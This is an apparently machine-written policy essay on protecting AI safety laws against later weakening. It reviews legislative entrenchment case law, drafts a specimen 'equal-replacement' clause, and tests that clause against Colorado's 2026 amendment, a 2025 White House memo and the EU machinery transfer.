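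British courts follow the same rule. Under a 1919 act on compensation for land the state took, conflicting provisions would have no effect. A 1925 housing act set lower compensation for some owners, and in *Ellen Street Estates v Minister of Health* (1934) the Court of Appeal applied the 1925 act.

Vermeule and Posner think legislatures should be able to bind their successors. They imagine a law that bans bicycles in a park and adds that only a two-thirds majority can lift the ban. A simple majority could repeal the two-thirds requirement first and the ban afterward, so the law must also require a two-thirds majority to repeal the requirement. They argue that this makes entrenchment possible, and that entrenchment is no more objectionable than sunset clauses or new agencies, which also shape what later legislatures can do.

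They expect several benefits. For example, a government could borrow more cheaply if it needed a supermajority to repudiate its debts. By the same logic, a company might be more willing to build an expensive AI testing laboratory if it expected the testing rule to last.

Critics reply that legislative entrenchment violates the original meaning of the US Constitution and would be harmful even if it were allowed. *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (Roberts and Chemerinsky, 2003) also responds at length to Vermeule and Posner. *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* (Gilbert, 2019) describes a trade-off in which entrenchment makes law more predictable but frustrates democratic majorities.

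The democratic objection is especially strong for AI, because lawmakers in 2026 know little about the systems of 2036. An equal-replacement clause would restrict later lawmakers less than a two-thirds rule, since they could choose a different method of protection, but they would still have to accept their predecessors' view of how much protection is enough. For now the dispute has no practical effect, because American courts apply the traditional rule.

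Vermeule and Posner also describe ways to get around the bicycle ban without repealing it. A later legislature could redefine "bicycle" to exclude anything made after 1900, fine police officers who write tickets, or give a tax cut to cyclists who are fined. Governments have already used similar tactics on AI rules. EU lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component, and the Bureau of Industry and Security told its staff not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A clause that mentioned only repeal would not have covered either action.

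### What can bind a legislature

A legislature must obey a constitution that it cannot change alone. California is the most useful example. Its constitution bars legislators from amending or repealing a statute that voters passed unless the voters agree or the statute allows it. Proposition 103, a 1988 insurance measure, lets legislators amend it by a two-thirds vote, but only to further its purposes. Legislators later exempted one kind of insurance from its rate controls, and the California Supreme Court struck down the exemption in *Amwest v. Wilson* (1995) because it did not further those purposes.

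That is close to an equal-replacement clause that binds the legislature itself. California voters could protect an AI law in the same way, although Congress could still preempt it. Colorado's constitution gives no such protection to statutes that voters pass, so supporters there would need a constitutional amendment.

"Manner and form" rules control how a legislature changes a law but leave the content to its members. In 1929 the Australian state of New South Wales passed a law that required a referendum to abolish its upper house or to repeal the referendum requirement itself. A new majority tried to do both without a referendum. In *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan* (1932), Britain's Privy Council ruled that it could not. But a British statute required the state to follow such rules, so the case gives little support for binding a parliament that is not subject to a higher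 law.

Treaties bind a country under international law, but they don't necessarily stop its legislature from passing laws that contradict them. In 1889 the U.S. Supreme Court applied an act that barred returning Chinese laborers even though it contradicted earlier treaties with China. A rollback of AI safety rules could therefore breach a treaty and still be fully effective in American courts.

EU law binds member states more firmly. In the *Factortame* litigation, British courts set aside parts of a 1988 fishing act that conflicted with EU law, even though the UK Parliament had passed the act after the country joined. Parliament regained the power to override EU law only when the UK left. A member state cannot pass a national law that weakens the AI Act, but the European Parliament and the Council can amend the act through the ordinary legislative procedure.

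Legislatures can also slow repeal without forbidding it. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013) notes that chambers could limit when members may introduce a bill, require hearings, or demand supermajorities at certain stages. Each house of Congress can change its own rules, so these obstacles last only as long as its members want them.

Politics can also protect a law. Levinson and Sachs (2015) distinguish formal entrenchment from functional entrenchment, which makes change harder in practice, for instance by moving decisions to an agency or an international body. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011) examines a related theory that social movements and the agencies carrying out the law entrench some major statutes. No AI statute is old enough to test that theory.

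### A specimen clause

An agency has only the powers that a legislature gives it, so a statute can forbid the agency to weaken a rule. Such a statute let judges stop the US Energy Department from lowering its air-conditioner standard. The sample clause below is aimed at agencies, and only its last part concerns later legislatures.

> 1. This section protects every duty in this act, and in any rule made under it, starting on the day the legislature enacts the duty or the agency publishes it.
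> 2. The agency may not repeal, narrow, postpone or suspend a protected duty, or adopt a policy of not enforcing it, unless an equal replacement applies.
> 3. A replacement is equal only if it covers at least the same companies, systems and uses, prevents or reveals at least as much of the same harm, and gives enforcers at least the same powers and penalties.
> 4. The Review Board decides whether a replacement is equal. The agency must prove that it is.
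> 5. At least 90 days before the Board decides, the agency must publish a comparison of each old duty with its replacement, and the supporting evidence.
> 6. The old duty stays in force until companies have to comply with the replacement.
> 7. If the replacement expires or a court annuls it, the old duty applies again, including to systems released in the meantime.
> 8. Any person whom the old duty protects, and any state attorney general, may ask a court to enforce this section.
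> 9. A later act overrides this section only if it names this section.

**Baseline (part 1).** The baseline includes duties that have not started to apply, because Colorado and the EU both changed their main duties before they applied. It also rises with each stricter rule, unlike the Collins Amendment's fixed 2010 floor for bank capital. An agency may therefore hesitate to publish a strict rule it could never relax.

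**Protected actions (part 2).** US courts usually refuse to review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule unless a statute limits that discretion, so the clause has to mention non-enforcement. It covers only a policy of non-enforcement, so an agency that lacks the staff to pursue every violation would not breach it.

The equivalence test (part 3) uses the words "the same harm", which are modeled on the Clean Air Act's same-pollutant requirement. Under this test, an agency could replace a yearly check for biased hiring software with continuous monitoring for bias, but not with a stricter cybersecurity duty.

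**Decision-maker and comparison (parts 4 and 5).** An agency that wants to drop a rule is a poor judge of whether the replacement is as good. A separate board helps, but a president may be able to replace its members, so courts still need to make the final decision. The published comparison lets outsiders check the judgment. The comparison would not work for a classified standard, like the one in the 2026 executive order on testing AI models, unless the board could see the classified parts.

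**Continuity and fallback (parts 6 and 7).** An agency gains nothing by finishing late, because companies keep following the old duty. Covering systems released in the meantime prevents a permanent exemption like the one in the EU's 2026 amendment. This coverage could be harsh on a company that relied on a replacement in good faith, so a court might need to give the company time to comply.

**Lawsuits (part 8).** Federal courts hear lawsuits only from people with a concrete injury, and Congress cannot waive this requirement. A benefit claimant who no longer receives a notice could probably show such an injury, but someone who fears that weaker testing makes a pandemic more likely probably could not. Lawmakers can partly solve this by giving state attorneys general a right to see companies' safety reports, since losing access to information the law entitles them to may count as an injury.

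**Later acts (part 9).** This part cannot bind a later legislature. In *Dorsey*, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that Congress can override such a requirement expressly or by implication. At most, courts would presume that an unclear later act had left the clause in force.

### Three replacements tested

The table applies the specimen as if it had covered each old rule.

| Element | Colorado's 2026 law | 2025 White House memo on agencies' AI | EU machinery transfer |
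|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule within the baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Same companies, systems and uses | Fail: drops legal services and exempts most health care | Fail, narrowly: exempts pilot projects | Fail: covers makers but not the factories that use the machines |
| Same harm prevented or revealed | Fail: no duty to look for discrimination | Fail: no separate duty to look for discrimination or give notice of bad decisions | Fail for now: the requirements do not exist yet |
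| Same enforcement | Fail until 2030: 60 days to fix most violations | Pass: agencies must still stop using AI that does not comply | Fail: each country sets its own maximum fine |
| Separate decision-maker | Fail: the legislature | Fail: the budget office itself | Fail: the Commission will judge its own requirements |
| Comparison published first | Fail | Fail | Fail, though lawmakers listed duties to carry over |
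| Old rule in force until the new one applies | Pass on paper | Fail: a gap of up to a year | Fail: lawmakers removed the old duties first |
| Fallback | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Someone can sue over unequal protection | Fail | Fail | Pass for governments, but probably not for workers |

#### Colorado

The 2024 act is within the baseline even though companies never had to carry out its duties. Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the act's effective date as May 17, 2024, long before companies were due to comply.

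The specimen clause would have protected the duties that companies most wanted to lose. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, call the risk programs and yearly impact assessments two of the old law's most burdensome requirements. The new law does improve human review, because the Colorado General Assembly's text requires a reviewer to look at the primary evidence and not simply default to the system's output. To count that as an equal replacement, the state would have had to show that reviewing individual complaints reveals as much discrimination as checking every system each year. That seems unlikely, because many rejected applicants never complain.

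Enforcement is more similar than the table suggests. The attorney general does not have to offer a company the 60 days to fix a violation if it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. From January 2028 he must also report each year how many cases he brought and how many companies got time to fix a violation, and a later comparison could use those figures.

The clause would not have stopped this change, because the legislature itself made it. Under part 9, the sponsors would have been asked to name the clause in their bill, which might have embarrassed them, but the bill passed both chambers by huge margins. The clause would have mattered more for Attorney General Phil Weiser, who confirmed that he would not enforce the old law in the summer of 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Under part 2, he could not have promised this without a court order or an equal replacement.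 Supporters of the 2024 act would then have bargained with its June 30 start date still ahead.

#### The federal memo

The specimen clause would have made the most difference to the 2025 memo on agencies' use of AI, because an office inside the executive branch was acting under a statute. If Congress had put the clause in the AI in Government Act of 2020, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) could still have merged its two categories of risky AI into one. But it would have had to keep the 2024 safeguards in force until the new ones applied. It would also have had to keep the notices to people harmed by a decision, or prove that something else worked as well.

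*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) states in a footnote that it creates no rights for the public. A person who lost the right to a notice would therefore need the right to sue that part 8 provides. Under the same footnote, the rest of the memo should stay in force if a court blocks one part of it, which would keep the remaining safeguards but not restore the old ones.

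A duty-by-duty comparison would also reveal smaller differences between the memos. Young (2024), in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, told agencies to report the risks of inequitable outcomes in their yearly lists of AI uses. Vought leaves the content of those lists to later instructions. Brookings notes that the new list of high-impact uses omits some that involve election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent. Such systems can still count as high-impact under the general definition, but agencies no longer have to presume that they do.

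Congress would also have to state OMB's powers clearly, because a clause that preserves safeguards is of little use if OMB never had the power to impose them. When OMB was preparing the 2024 memo, a commenter doubted that it could order agencies to stop using AI that broke the rules. OMB (2024) relied on the AI in Government Act in its reply.

A replacement memo with equal requirements might still not have provided equal protection. Policy analyst Quinn Anex-Ries told FedScoop that the 2025 guidance kept the core requirements on paper, but that it "remains to be seen how faithfully" agencies would follow it.

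#### The machinery transfer

EU lawmakers moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime before anyone had written the replacement requirements, so the equivalence test cannot be applied yet. The regulation lists the AI Act articles that the new requirements must reflect. The list covers most of manufacturers' technical duties but leaves out Article 26, which sets rules for companies that use high-risk systems. Under that article, a factory that runs a robot would have had to assign trained people to oversee its AI and monitor how it worked. Workplace safety law may cover some of these duties.

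The regulation also lets either the Parliament or the Council revoke the Commission's power to write the requirements at any time. If either did so before the Commission finished, makers of AI for machinery would have no AI-specific requirements to meet.

The Parliament and the Council made the transfer themselves, so a clause in the AI Act could not have prevented it. If they had followed part 6, they would have kept machinery under the act until equal requirements applied.

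### Why equal protection is hard to measure for AI

Officials can compare two pollution controls by how many tons of the same pollutant each one cuts. Many AI duties instead require a procedure, such as writing a safety plan or assessing a system once a year, and these procedures have no common unit. Comparing them requires an estimate of how much harm each prevents, and nobody had any results from Colorado's 2024 act to base one on.

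It is harder to judge whether a replacement rule is equal to the original when the disasters they are meant to prevent are rare. If no AI-assisted pandemic happens under either of two testing rules, a board cannot tell from the record which was better. It could use indirect evidence instead. For example, it could give auditors a model with ten hidden dangerous abilities and count how many they find under each rule. The results would be informative, but companies could learn to pass the exercise without making their products safer.

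A threshold can lose its effect even if it stays the same. California's law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2025 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2028, one-eighth of the threshold. A replacement law with the same threshold would look equal but cover fewer dangerous models. Cheaper chips could also bring harmless models above the threshold, so raising it does not always weaken the rule.

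A narrower rule can also protect more people if someone enforces it. Suppose a law requires 1,000 employers to test their hiring software, but only 10% comply because nobody checks. A replacement covers only the 300 largest employers but pays for inspections, and 90% of them comply. The number of employers testing their software rises from 100 to 270. The specimen clause would not allow this replacement because it no longer covers the other 700 employers.

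The agency could get the same benefit by adding inspections for the 300 and leaving the old duty in place for everyone else. That is safer for applicants at small companies, but a clause that works this way encourages agencies to add rules and never remove any. After several such changes, small employers might face duties that nobody enforces but that still cost careful companies money.

### Keeping bad rules from becoming permanent

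The best argument against an equal-replacement clause is that it protects bad rules along with good ones, as it might have done with the AI Diffusion Rule. Early AI rules probably contain more mistakes than appliance standards, because the people who wrote them had less experience to draw on.

The specimen clause's outcome-based test partly solves this problem. A replacement must prevent or reveal as much harm as the old duty, so a company could swap a 200-page report for an automated test that finds more faults. But even a duty that prevents nothing would have to keep its full coverage and penalties. A drafter could fix this by borrowing the Clean Water Act's exception for technical mistakes, so that the board could approve a weaker duty if the agency showed that the old one rested on an error or had not reduced the harm. The agency should have to prove this with evidence from the rule's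 operation, because otherwise it could call any unpopular rule a mistake before the rule took effect.

A scheduled review would catch rules that have become outdated. Unlike a sunset date, which ends a duty if nobody acts, a review leaves the duty in force. Recent AI laws and bills combine these devices in different ways.

| Measure | How it can adapt | Limit on weakening | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
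| EU AI Act | The Commission can change the list of high-risk uses and the computing threshold for the most capable models | It can remove a use only if overall protection does not fall | Duties continue |
| California's SB 53 | From 2027, a state department recommends new definitions every year | None on the legislature | Duties continue |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Officials may set minimum standards for safety plans | None on Congress | Most federal safety duties end after three years |
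| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Officials can raise the thresholds that decide who is covered | None on raising them, and they cannot lower them | Duties continue |
| Colorado's 2026 law | The attorney general can define when software "materially influences" a decision | The wording of the statute | Duties continue, and the 60-day period to fix violations ends in 2030 |

The EU's approach is closest to the specimen clause, because the Commission can add to the list or remove from it but must preserve protection when it removes something. Its weakness is that the Commission itself judges whether it has preserved protection. The FRONTIER Act adapts in the wrong direction for safety. If training became eight times more efficient, officials could not lower the computing threshold to keep covering models with the same abilities.

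California's yearly recommendations are formally weaker because legislators can ignore them, but they give legislators a regular reason to update the law before it becomes obsolete. In June 2025, a group of experts convened by Governor Newsom advised that the state should be able to revise its thresholds, and even replace the measures they use, as the technology changed. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different solution that year in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. They would decide which companies to regulate based mainly on features of the developer, such as its spending on AI research, instead of features of each model. The FRONTIER Act's spending test is similar. A spending test goes out of date more slowly than a computing threshold, but it could miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply.

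Colorado's sunset date is unusual because it ends a concession to companies and leaves their duties in place. If legislators do nothing before 2030, enforcement becomes stricter. Lawmakers who need a compromise to pass an AI safety law could likewise give companies relief that expires unless legislators vote to extend it.
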